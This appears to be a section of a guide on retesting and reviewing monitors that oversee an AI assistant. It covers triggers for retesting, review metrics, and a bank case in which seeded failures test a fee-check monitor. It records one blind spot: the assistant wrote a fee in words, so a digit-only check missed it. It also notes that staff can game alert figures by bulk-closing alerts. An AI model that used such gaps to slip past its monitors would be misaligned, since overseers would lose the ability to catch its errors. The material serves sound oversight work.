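
### When to test again

A test result describes the control on the day of the test. Several kinds of change can make it out of date.

| Change | What may go wrong | What to test |
|---|---|---|
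| New model | The system fails in new ways, or a model used as the monitor judges differently | The full set of seeds |
| New prompt | Answers change form and no longer match the rule | A few seeds for each affected control |
| New tool | The agent can take actions that no control covers | The grid, then seeds that use the tool |
| New language | A filter discards the conversations | Seeds in that language |
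| New log format | The monitor reads empty or wrong fields | The count of records received, then a few seeds |
| New staff rota | Alerts go to someone who has left or is off duty | One seed followed to a decision on each shift |
| New vendor | Logs stop arriving, or each company expects the other to read the alerts | The heartbeat, then a seed that crosses between the companies |

Other teams usually make these changes, so the control's owner may not hear about them. Building the test into the release process is safer. The release software could plant three seeds before a change goes live everywhere and halt the release if the monitor misses all three. Scheduled tests are still necessary because a supplier may change its service without telling anyone.

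### The periodic review

Between tests, a few figures can show whether a control is deteriorating.

| Measure | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Age of the oldest unread alert | Any alert past its time limit, which an average could hide |
| Share of alerts read in time | A fall, counting overdue unread alerts as late |
| Precision | A fall, which may lead reviewers to stop trusting the alerts |
| Alerts a week, compared with the expected number | Unusual silence as well as a flood |
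| Share of expected records received | Any workload that has dropped out |
| Share of seeds flagged, opened and recognised | The stage at which most are lost |
| Days since the last test | A missed test date, or a change since the test |

Staff can improve the first two figures by closing old alerts in bulk without reading them. Seeds help expose this because some of the closed alerts will be planted failures that nobody recognised.

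By its July review, the bank's fee check has raised 36 alerts, 10 of them real, for a precision of 28%. With so few alerts, the true precision could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 45%. The engineers opened 33 of the alerts by the 11 am deadline. The other three arrived on Fridays, when the engineer on duty spends the morning in a release meeting, so the bank gives Friday's alerts to someone else.

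The bank then runs its seeded test with the imaginary product, in English and French over three days. It expects six alerts and gets five. One alert is missing because the assistant wrote the fee as "douze dollars", and the check searches only for digits.

The engineers leave one of the five alerts unopened to test the escalation steps. At 3 pm the software correctly switches off answers about the imaginary fee, and no customer notices. But the deputy, Luc Martel, never received the 11 am call, because the software had phoned a number he gave up in May. The bank replaces that number with the number of a duty phone, which is handed to whoever is deputising.
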